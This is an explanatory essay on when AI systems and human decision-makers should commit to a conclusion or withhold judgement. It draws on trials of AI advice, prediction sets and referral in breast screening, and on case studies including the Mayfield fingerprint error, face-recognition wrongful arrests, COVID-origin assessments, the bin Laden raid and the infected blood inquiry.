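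| Switched to the recommended option | Always advised | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves most expert | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Among the self-rated experts, withholding seems to have kept acceptance from falling rather than raised it. The fall in acceptance among the other users could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups probably is not.

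Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' result to lower mental effort, since they had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own opinions. The evidence for this is weak, because lower effort explains only about 2.3 of the 15 points in their analysis. They found almost no effect by any other route, but their model assumed that any such effect was the same for experts and non-experts, so opposite effects in the two groups could have cancelled out.

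The experiment also can't show whether withholding bad advice improves decisions, because all the advice was sound and the system withheld it at random. Participants, however, were told that the system would advise them when its input was judged beneficial.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) is more informative about bad advice. It reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose a model that nearly always got these questions wrong. Participants could always answer "I don't know".

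| Share of "I don't know" answers | No AI | AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | 36% | 6% |
| Same, with prepared wrong answers | 44% | 3% |
| Advice on request, money at stake, reminder before each question | 41% | 8% |
| Advice displayed automatically, money at stake, same reminder | 39% | 7% |

In the experiment that also measured confidence, when no money was at stake, people were right 28% of the time without AI and 10% with it. Average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. The group without AI approximates what would have happened if the model had withheld all these answers, so the result is fairly direct evidence that withholding can improve the final decision.

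When money was at stake, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents and "I don't know" cost nothing, so people should have answered only when they were more than 50% sure. Under these stakes, people without AI were right only 33% of the time, which means they were already answering too often. With AI advice, the figure was 17%.

In the study by Marcoccia and colleagues, people often failed to recognise worthless answers. An investigator who would have written "undetermined" without help may conclude that a fire was arson because that was a model's answer. The advice in the study was wrong by design, so the results don't show that people should say "I don't know" more often when a model is usually right.

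### Shortlists instead of one answer

A system can also offer a shortlist instead of a single answer. Conformal prediction sets are shortlists whose length varies with the model's uncertainty, and their main trials with people took place in 2024. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared them with no help and with lists that always contained three labels. The two kinds of list included the right label about equally often. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in online comments, or types of name in sentences. Each condition had 50 participants for each task.

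People did better with prediction sets than with lists of three on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time with sets and 55.4% with lists of three. But the model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time, so people would have done better by always accepting it. The model alone was also more accurate than people on the names task, but people were more accurate than the model on the photographs, even without help.

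The sets helped most when they contained only one label, which amounts to endorsing that label. Much of their advantage over the fixed lists may therefore come from these cases. Cresswell and colleagues did not include a group that saw only the model's first choice, so their trial can't show whether a set is better than a single answer.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) gave 600 people 16 photographs each to label, with 1,000 possible labels. Average accuracy was 41% in the group that saw no advice, 63% in the group that saw the model's top answer, 64% with its top ten answers and 66% with a prediction set. The sets were slightly ahead overall, but the researchers had distorted 12 of the 16 photographs with blur, snow or frost, and the sets did relatively well on the hard photographs among these.

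On easy distorted photographs, people were right about 90% of the time with one answer and 80% with a set, although the sets always contained the right label. The hard ones gave a different result:

| Hard distorted photographs | No advice | One answer | Ten answers | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller sets (30 labels on average) | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Larger sets (91 labels on average) | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

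The model's top answer was wrong for all ten photographs in the upper row and for nine of the ten in the lower row. In both rows, people did better with no advice than with the top answer alone. For the photographs with larger sets, people also did as well with no advice as with a set, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may be best to withhold predictions for such photographs. With only ten photographs in each row, a few unusual ones could account for much of the difference between the rows.

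A shortlist of three possible causes of a fire cannot grow to 91 entries, so the trial by Cresswell and colleagues is closer to the warehouse case. However, *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way for a decision-maker to use a prediction set is underdefined. For example, probabilities of 0.62 for arson and 0.32 for an electrical fault led earlier to the same shortlist as 0.48 and 0.46. An investigator who sees only the two names can't tell which probabilities produced them, and so can't tell how much other evidence would change the order.

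Six of the 158 physicians who left comments in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) complained about a similar problem. The system gave them a recommended treatment, options to consider or options to avoid. "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence," one wrote. Twenty-three wanted to know what to do rather than what not to do. These comments show what the physicians liked, which may differ from what helped them treat patients. A system that accurately reports a near tie will frustrate some people because the uncertainty itself is frustrating.

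### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller went further in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), proposing "evaluative AI", in which the system need not recommend anything. The user chooses a hypothesis and asks for the evidence for and against it. The system can also filter out unlikely options or suggest new ones. Miller wanted people to rely on the evidence instead of on a recommendation.

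Early tests disagreed on whether showing people evidence for and against each hypothesis improves their decisions. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, found that people decided more accurately with such evidence than with a recommendation or with explanations alone. They also relied on the system less, and were slightly more likely to disregard it when it could have helped. Later that year, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* reported no improvement in decisions. Everyone who received evidence took longer to decide, and many engaged with it only superficially.

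The second result suggests that listing arguments may not make readers think harder. If an investigator skims the evidence for and against arson, the report takes extra time without improving the finding.

Accuracy alone can also miss a change in how readily people commit. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared five arrangements with 290 people, who judged whether a theme was present in a text. Some had no AI, some received a recommendation in one of three forms, and some explored the evidence and its uncertainty without one. The study measured how well people told the two kinds of text apart, and also their decision criterion,

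$$c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H)+Z(F)]$$

where $H$ is the share of texts containing the theme in which the person reports it, $F$ is the share of the other texts in which they report it by mistake, and $Z$ converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher $c$ means that the person needs more evidence before reporting the theme.

Suppose one reader has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, and another has rates of 63% and 9%. They are equally good at telling the texts apart, but $c$, the measure of bias, is 0 for the first reader and 0.5 for the second. As the paper's title indicates, equal performance between arrangements can hide a difference in bias. A fire service that compared two displays only by accuracy might not notice that one of them made its investigators more willing to report arson.

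### Referral in breast screening

Breast screening is well suited to using a model to settle clear cases. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, many programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently. Radiologists are in short supply, yet they read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer.

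In 2022, Christian Leibig and colleagues used past examinations from Germany to simulate a system in which a model classified the examinations it was confident about and referred the rest to a radiologist. On examinations from two sites that had played no part in its development, the model alone did worse than the average radiologist. Its sensitivity (the share of cancers found) was 84.6% against 87.2%, and its specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) was 91.3% against 93.4%. At one setting, the model classified 63% of the examinations, and the combination beat the radiologist alone by 2.6 percentage points on sensitivity and 1.0 point on specificity. A model that is worse than people overall can therefore still improve a team's results if it decides only the cases it handles better than they do.

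CoDoC, a system that Google researchers presented in 2023, learns from past cases when to accept a model's prediction and when to defer to a clinician. In a simulation on British screening records, it produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading while missing the same share of cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%.

Both simulations took the radiologists' decisions from old records. They therefore assumed that radiologists would read a referred mammogram as they had read it in an ordinary batch, without being told that it was hard for a model to classify. Bondi and colleagues found that this assumption failed for photographs of animals. In screening, referral could make radiologists read better or worse, since they might look harder at referred cases or tire of a pile without easy ones.

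The Swedish MASAI trial avoided this problem by randomising women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the interim results, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, gives the later ones:

| Analysis | AI-supported reading compared with double reading |
|---|---|
| First 80,033 women | 6.1 and 5.1 cancers found per 1,000 women; 2.2% and 2.0% recalled; false positives 1.5% in both groups |
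| Later analysis of detection | 6.4 and 5.0 cancers per 1,000; 44% less reading; no significant rise in false positives |
| Latest analysis | sensitivity 6.7 points higher; specificity 98.5% in both groups; 12% fewer interval cancers |

Interval cancers appear between screenings, after a woman has been told she is clear. They matter because a programme can find more cancers by finding harmless ones, whereas a drop in interval cancers would suggest that it had found dangerous ones earlier. The 12% drop could be due to chance, but it makes it unlikely that screening with AI support missed many more dangerous cancers than screening without it.

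MASAI is strong evidence for AI-supported screening, but it did not test abstention. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the software sorted examinations by risk. Low-risk and intermediate-risk examinations went to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. The software never settled a case by itself or singled out the cases it was unsure about. Two radiologists still read a mammogram when the software was almost certain it showed cancer, whereas an abstaining system would have answered that case and referred the doubtful ones. The software also gave the radiologists decision support, so the trial can't show how much of the extra detection came from the sorting.

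The effect of a cutoff in such a system depends on the software version. In MASAI, examinations with scores from 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those with a score of 10 went to two. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in the trial with a newer one on past examinations. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. With the trial's cutoff unchanged, the newer version would reduce the share of these cancers read by only one radiologist from 12.9% to 6.5%.

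Both versions gave lower scores to about 55% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings. Some of these cancers may have been invisible at the time, but a low score still does not make an examination a clear case. A system that settled all low-scoring examinations without a radiologist would need its own trial.

### Workload, delay and a skewed mix of cases

A system that refers only a few cases may save less work than it seems to, because the cases it keeps may be the quick ones. Bondi and colleagues estimated that people would need 3 hours a month for the deferred photographs, compared with 302 hours for all 109,000. The larger figure allows ten seconds for each photograph, but they also estimated that an easy one takes about one second. At that rate, people could sort the whole month's collection in about 33 hours, so the system would save them about 30 hours rather than 300.

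Referred cases take longer partly because they have no easy answer. A fire report may have to wait for a senior investigator. Even a short wait can be dangerous for a patient with sepsis, so a system that withholds a recommendation should still show the physician the information it has.

Referral also changes the mix of cases that people see. In *Too Much of the Same* (2026), 226 people classified 150 pictures of galaxies that a system had deferred. Some people saw an even split of smooth and non-smooth galaxies, while others saw a set in which 90% were of one kind. The paper reports that the skewed mixes led people to make mistakes. If a model refers mostly electrical fires, investigators may come to expect an electrical fault and miss the occasional arson.

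### Unequal effects on different groups

Abstention can reduce the average error rate while making a system worse for some of the people it serves. Erik Jones and colleagues showed this on several image and language data sets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). The harm occurs when a model is often confidently wrong about one group, because a confidence threshold then removes few of that group's errors.

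Suppose a model names the cause of 900 shop fires and 100 fires in battery stores, and a threshold then withholds its least confident answers:

| | Wrong without a threshold | Wrong with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Shop fires | 90 of 900 (10%) | 15 of 750 (2%) |
| Battery fires | 40 of 100 (40%) | 35 of 70 (50%) |
| All fires | 130 of 1,000 (13%) | 50 of 820 (6%) |

The bottom row shows that the overall error rate falls by more than half, but it doesn't show that the rate for battery fires rises from 40% to 50%. The rate for battery fires rises because the threshold withholds 25 right answers and only 5 wrong ones.

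Jones and colleagues found that abstention can still work well when a model is equally accurate for every group before it withholds anything. Making the fire model equally accurate would probably require many more solved battery fires. Until then, the fire service could refer every battery fire to an investigator. That would prevent the model's 35 wrong findings, but investigators would have to decide all 100 fires themselves, and the service would gain only if they were wrong about fewer than 40 of them.

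## Cases of commitment and of withheld judgement

Trials give averages over many decisions, but official inquiries and court records let us follow a single decision, sometimes day by day, and ask whether the top-scoring explanation would have met a threshold, margin or floor on the evidence available at the time.

### The Madrid fingerprint

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van and sent images of fingerprints from the bag abroad. On 19 March, the FBI attributed one of the prints to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, but it belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The US Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) reconstructs the mistake.

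An examiner marked seven features of the print and searched a database covering more than 47 million people. The computer returned 20 candidates from its criminal file and ranked Mayfield's print fourth. The examiner decided it matched and, as was normal, didn't compare the remaining candidates.

The print could have come from Mayfield, from another candidate or from somebody not on the list, such as Daoud, who was not in the database. Before anyone compared the prints, somebody not on the list was the most likely source, because only a small fraction of such searches had ever led to an identification.

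| Test | Evidence in March 2004 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold: at least 12 matching features | examiners counted 15 | pass |
| Margin: a clear lead in the computer's ranking | fourth of 20 | fail |
| Floor: no unexplained difference between the prints | one whole corner did not match | pass, after the examiners explained it away |

The FBI required no fixed number of matching features, but Spain and several other countries used a threshold of 12. Ten of the 15 features also matched Daoud's finger, but the other five matched nothing on it. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that the examiners had read features into blurred parts of the print after seeing them on Mayfield's finger. A count of only those ten features would have failed the threshold of 12 but passed a threshold of eight, which a fingerprint expert in the case said many American laboratories found sufficient.

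FBI examiners told the inspectors that they paid more attention to the gap between the top candidate and the rest than to the score. In searches that led to an identification, the person identified ranked first more than 80% of the time and in the top three more than 90% of the time. Mayfield's fourth place was therefore a reason for extra care. But a rule that accepted only first-ranked candidates would have blocked up to a fifth of identifications, most of them presumably right. Even if Mayfield had led the other 19 candidates by a wide margin, that would not have ruled out Daoud.

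The FBI did have a plausibility floor, the "one discrepancy rule", under which a single difference between two prints prevents an identification unless the examiner has a valid explanation for it. The upper left part of the Madrid print didn't match Mayfield's, and the examiners attributed that part to a second touch, perhaps by someone else. They also had explanations for several other differences, each of which the inspectors found plausible, but the inspectors thought the identification required too many rationalisations. If an identification needs four independent explanations, each 80% likely to be right, the chance that all four are right is 41%. A floor should therefore apply to all the explanations together.

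Second opinions did not correct the error. A second FBI examiner, who knew the first one's conclusion, confirmed it, and so did a unit chief. On 13 April the Spanish police reported that the prints did not match. Two days later, before finding out why the Spanish disagreed, the FBI laboratory repeated that it was absolutely confident. The FBI's investigation had found nothing that specifically linked Mayfield to the bombings, but agents arrested him on 6 May, partly because they feared that press coverage would prompt him to flee or destroy evidence. On 19 May an independent court-appointed expert also attributed the print to Mayfield, and the same day the Spanish police identified it as Daoud's.

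A judge released Mayfield the next day. He had spent 14 days in custody, and the FBI formally apologised, according to a follow-up by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. The FBI then declared that the print had never been good enough to identify anyone, but in July it used the same print to identify Daoud. Setting the print aside at the start would have protected Mayfield, but it would also have prevented the correct identification of Daoud.

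The inspectors recommended that examiners record the features of a crime-scene print before looking closely at a candidate's. They also recommended that the laboratory slip non-matching pairs into the work of those who check identifications. An analyst can adapt the first recommendation by writing down what the burn patterns show before reading which cause a model ranks first.

### Arrests after face searches

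In November 2023, a man allegedly tried to get a young girl to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, with him. Police arrested Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. According to a police report cited in Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), face-recognition software had matched him to the suspect with 93% confidence. Prosecutors dropped the charge more than two months after the arrest, when his lawyer provided evidence that he had been at work on the day of the incident.

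Most of the details come from the complaint in Dillon's lawsuit. According to the complaint, an officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a screen, so the image was poor and the face was partly in shadow. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* quotes the complaint as saying that the software included Dillon in "a list of possible matches" and that the investigating officer treated this as a near-certain identification.

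A face-search score of 93% should count towards a commitment threshold of 0.90 only if it is a calibrated probability, and such scores usually measure how alike two images are. Suppose a database holds 20 million people and one stranger in a million looks enough like the culprit to score 93%. The search would find about 20 such strangers. Even if the culprit were also in the database and scored as high, each of these 21 people would have about a 5% chance of being the culprit.

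A margin might have shown that several people scored almost as high as Dillon, but it would not have helped if the culprit was missing from the database and Dillon was the closest lookalike.

The most useful test would have been a plausibility floor that considered the rest of the evidence. The restaurant's manager had recognised the suspect as a regular customer, which was unlikely for a man from the other end of the state. Licence-plate readers had not detected Dillon's vehicles in the town around the time of the incident. The suspect had also collected an order placed in advance, so the restaurant probably had an account or payment record that could identify him. The complaint alleges that the police never asked for it. The arrest came nine months after the incident, so requesting the record would have caused little delay.

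Contrary evidence does not prevent an arrest when officers explain it away. In Reno, a casino's software flagged Jason Killinger as a man the casino had banned, reportedly with 100% certainty. Killinger was carrying a valid driving licence in his own name. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the arresting officer suspected him of conspiring with someone at the state's motor vehicle department. The officer later testified that the arrest required corroboration and that there was none.

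Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 after a face recognition match, and prosecutors dropped the case after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed in November 2026. The judge said that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", which implies that no score is high enough to justify an arrest without corroboration. The ruling did not decide whether the detective had relied on the match alone.

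Angela Lipps of Tennessee also sued over a wrong arrest. She spent six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. The police deny wrongdoing, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026).

### The origin of COVID-19

US intelligence agencies have spent years weighing two explanations of the pandemic. The first person infected may have caught the virus from an animal, or a laboratory or other research-related incident may have been responsible. The National Intelligence Council (NIC), which produces assessments for the agencies as a group, has given its own view alongside theirs:

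| Assessment | Animal | Laboratory or research | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | four agencies and the NIC | FBI | three agencies |
| June 2023 | four agencies and the NIC | FBI, Department of Energy | CIA and one other |
| January 2025 | four agencies and the NIC | FBI, Department of Energy, CIA | presumably one |

The last row comes from a memo described in U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. In *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter that favours the laboratory explanation, Hart reports that the FBI had moderate confidence and that the CIA and the Department of Energy had low confidence. In 2021 the agencies that favoured an animal source also had low confidence.

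In US intelligence, low confidence means the evidence is too fragmentary or poorly corroborated to support a firm conclusion. With only two explanations, the "more likely" one needs a probability just over 0.5, so an agency that puts a laboratory incident at 0.55 and another that puts it at 0.45 announce opposite conclusions, although they nearly agree. Both would withhold judgement under a commitment threshold of 0.80. Requiring a large enough margin between the two explanations would give the same result. A plausibility floor would exclude neither explanation, since the agencies consider both plausible.

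The agencies have not published their probabilities, so outsiders cannot tell how close the two explanations are. The CIA's reason for no longer being undecided is also unclear. ASCP's *CIA Now Says SARS-CoV-2 Is More Likely To Have Been Leaked* (2025) cites an NBC report that analysts had reviewed existing information and had no new intelligence. They may have found a good reason to weigh the old evidence differently, or the agency may have lowered its threshold without changing its view of the evidence.

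Lyons-Weiler, in *JUDICIAL WATCH SUES CIA OVER ACCESS TO FAUCI COMMUNICATIONS*, describes allegations by a CIA officer, James Erdman, that in August 2021 the agency moved from favouring a laboratory incident to a neutral position within about five days. Erdman said the documents his team held did not explain the change. New information, a flaw in the draft or political pressure could each have caused it. If an agency recorded its probability and its threshold on each date, an auditor could at least see which had changed.

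Withholding judgement to wait for evidence makes sense only if somebody is looking for it. Hart quotes an October 2023 memo saying that proof that a Chinese laboratory had held the virus or a close relative would significantly support a laboratory origin. But for the first two knowledge gaps it lists, the memo says "No specific action planned." The January 2025 memo mentions plans for an independent panel of outside experts, but U.S. Right to Know could not tell from it whether anyone set the panel up.

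By June 2026, a statement from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, was referring to the virus's "lab-leak origins" as a fact. Yet the next day, *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* (Çebi Demir, 2026) reported that the agencies had reached no definitive conclusion. Any low-confidence endorsement carries the risk that people will repeat the conclusion and leave out the confidence level. "Both explanations remain plausible" is harder to misuse, and it is enough to justify both safer laboratories and tighter control of the wildlife trade.

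### The Abbottabad raid

In 2010 the CIA traced a courier who had worked for Osama bin Laden to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. A tall man sometimes walked in the courtyard but never left the compound, and nobody managed to photograph his face. He could have been bin Laden, another al-Qaeda member or a criminal in hiding.

Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser report in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015) that officials' estimates of the chance that bin Laden was living in the Abbottabad compound ran from 30% or 40% up to 95%. President Obama found the discussion confusing and treated the odds as roughly even. At a threshold of 0.80, only the more confident officials could have endorsed the bin Laden explanation. A margin rule might have allowed them to endorse it even at 50%, since the other explanations would have split the remaining 50%.

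Obama didn't need to endorse any explanation, because he only had to decide whether to act. If $p$ is the probability that bin Laden was there, $G$ the value of finding him and $L$ the harm done by raiding the wrong house, a raid is better than doing nothing when

$$pG>(1-p)L, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{G}{L}>\frac{1-p}{p}$$

| Probability that bin Laden was there | A raid is worthwhile if finding him outweighs a mistaken raid by a factor of more than |
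|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.05 |

Anyone who thought that finding bin Laden was worth at least three times the harm of a mistaken raid could therefore support a raid whichever estimate they accepted. The officials did not have to agree on the probability before making the decision.

They could also have waited for more evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range of estimates can always be condensed into a single probability, and that a statement of confidence is most useful when it indicates how far new information might shift that probability. Waiting would have been attractive if another month of surveillance could have moved the estimate from 50% to 5%, but if the CIA had little prospect of learning more, it would mainly have increased the risk of a leak.

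Obama chose to raid the compound rather than bomb it. A raid would put soldiers at risk but establish who lived there, whereas bombing might destroy the proof. On 2 May 2011, local time, US forces found bin Laden in the compound and killed him.

### Waiting for proof about blood products

Mayfield and Dillon suffered because investigators committed too early. In Britain in the 1980s, waiting for proof did harm.

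British doctors treated haemophilia with clotting concentrates, many of them made in the United States from the pooled plasma of thousands of donors. When people with haemophilia began to develop AIDS, some scientists suspected an infection carried in the blood. Others thought repeated doses of foreign protein might be damaging the patients' immune systems.

In May 1983 Spence Galbraith, who ran the public health centre that monitored infectious diseases in England and Wales, urged the health department to withdraw products made from American blood donated after 1978 until the risk of AIDS was clearer. This precaution did not require anyone to endorse the infection explanation. In July an expert committee advised against withdrawal, partly because there was no adequate replacement supply. The government said publicly that there was "no conclusive proof" that blood products transmitted AIDS.

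The Infected Blood Inquiry, chaired by Brian Langstaff, criticised both the decision and the public statements in its 2024 report. About 1,250 people with bleeding disorders in the UK contracted HIV, including about 380 children. Roughly three quarters of those infected have died. Many had probably caught the virus before Galbraith wrote his letter, so a withdrawal in 1983 could not have saved them all. It would also have left some patients with less effective treatment for dangerous bleeding.

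Even so, the lack of conclusive proof was a poor reason to continue as before. Suppose infecting a patient is ten times as bad as giving them a less convenient treatment. The safer treatment is then better whenever the chance of infection is above 10%. If the chance were 40%, a scientist could reasonably refuse to endorse the infection explanation, but a doctor who waited for that endorsement before switching treatments would be using far too high a threshold.

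### Selection and hindsight

Cases like these can show how a rule fails in practice. It would be hard to predict from the mathematics that examiners would start to see features because a candidate had them, or that an officer would suspect a conspiracy rather than doubt a match. But we can't infer from them how often such failures happen.

A member of a fingerprint certification board told the Mayfield inspectors that he had encountered 25 to 30 wrong identifications in 14 years, and that all but one had begun with a computer search. This is a good reason to be careful with search results, but to calculate an error rate we would also need to know how many correct identifications began the same way. Common Dreams counts at least 15 wrongful arrests in the United States due to face searches. That count leaves out correct matches, which don't lead to wrongful arrest lawsuits, and it may also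 miss innocent people who pleaded guilty.

Excessive caution is even harder to detect. A wrongly accused man knows that something has gone wrong, but a patient may never learn that officials considered withdrawing a product. If an investigator writes "undetermined" and the truth never emerges, nobody can tell whether the caution was justified. This may remain true of the reports on the origin of COVID-19.

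Judging a rule by how one case turned out is also a mistake. Michael Morell, then the CIA's deputy director, told Obama that the circumstantial evidence for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq had been stronger than the evidence for bin Laden's presence in Abbottabad. Yet bin Laden was in Abbottabad, and the conclusion about Iraq was false. If leaders approve ten raids at even odds, they should expect about five to hit the wrong house, and the decisions to launch those five can be as sound as the others. Conversely, the identification of Mayfield would have been unsound even if the print had been his.

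Hindsight also makes it easy to choose a cutoff that would have prevented a known mistake. Requiring twelve matching features, honestly counted, would have protected Mayfield, but so would setting aside every imperfect print. To compare such rules fairly, an analyst has to fix each one in advance and apply it, without knowing the answers, to a mixture of cases that includes some in which the leading explanation was right.
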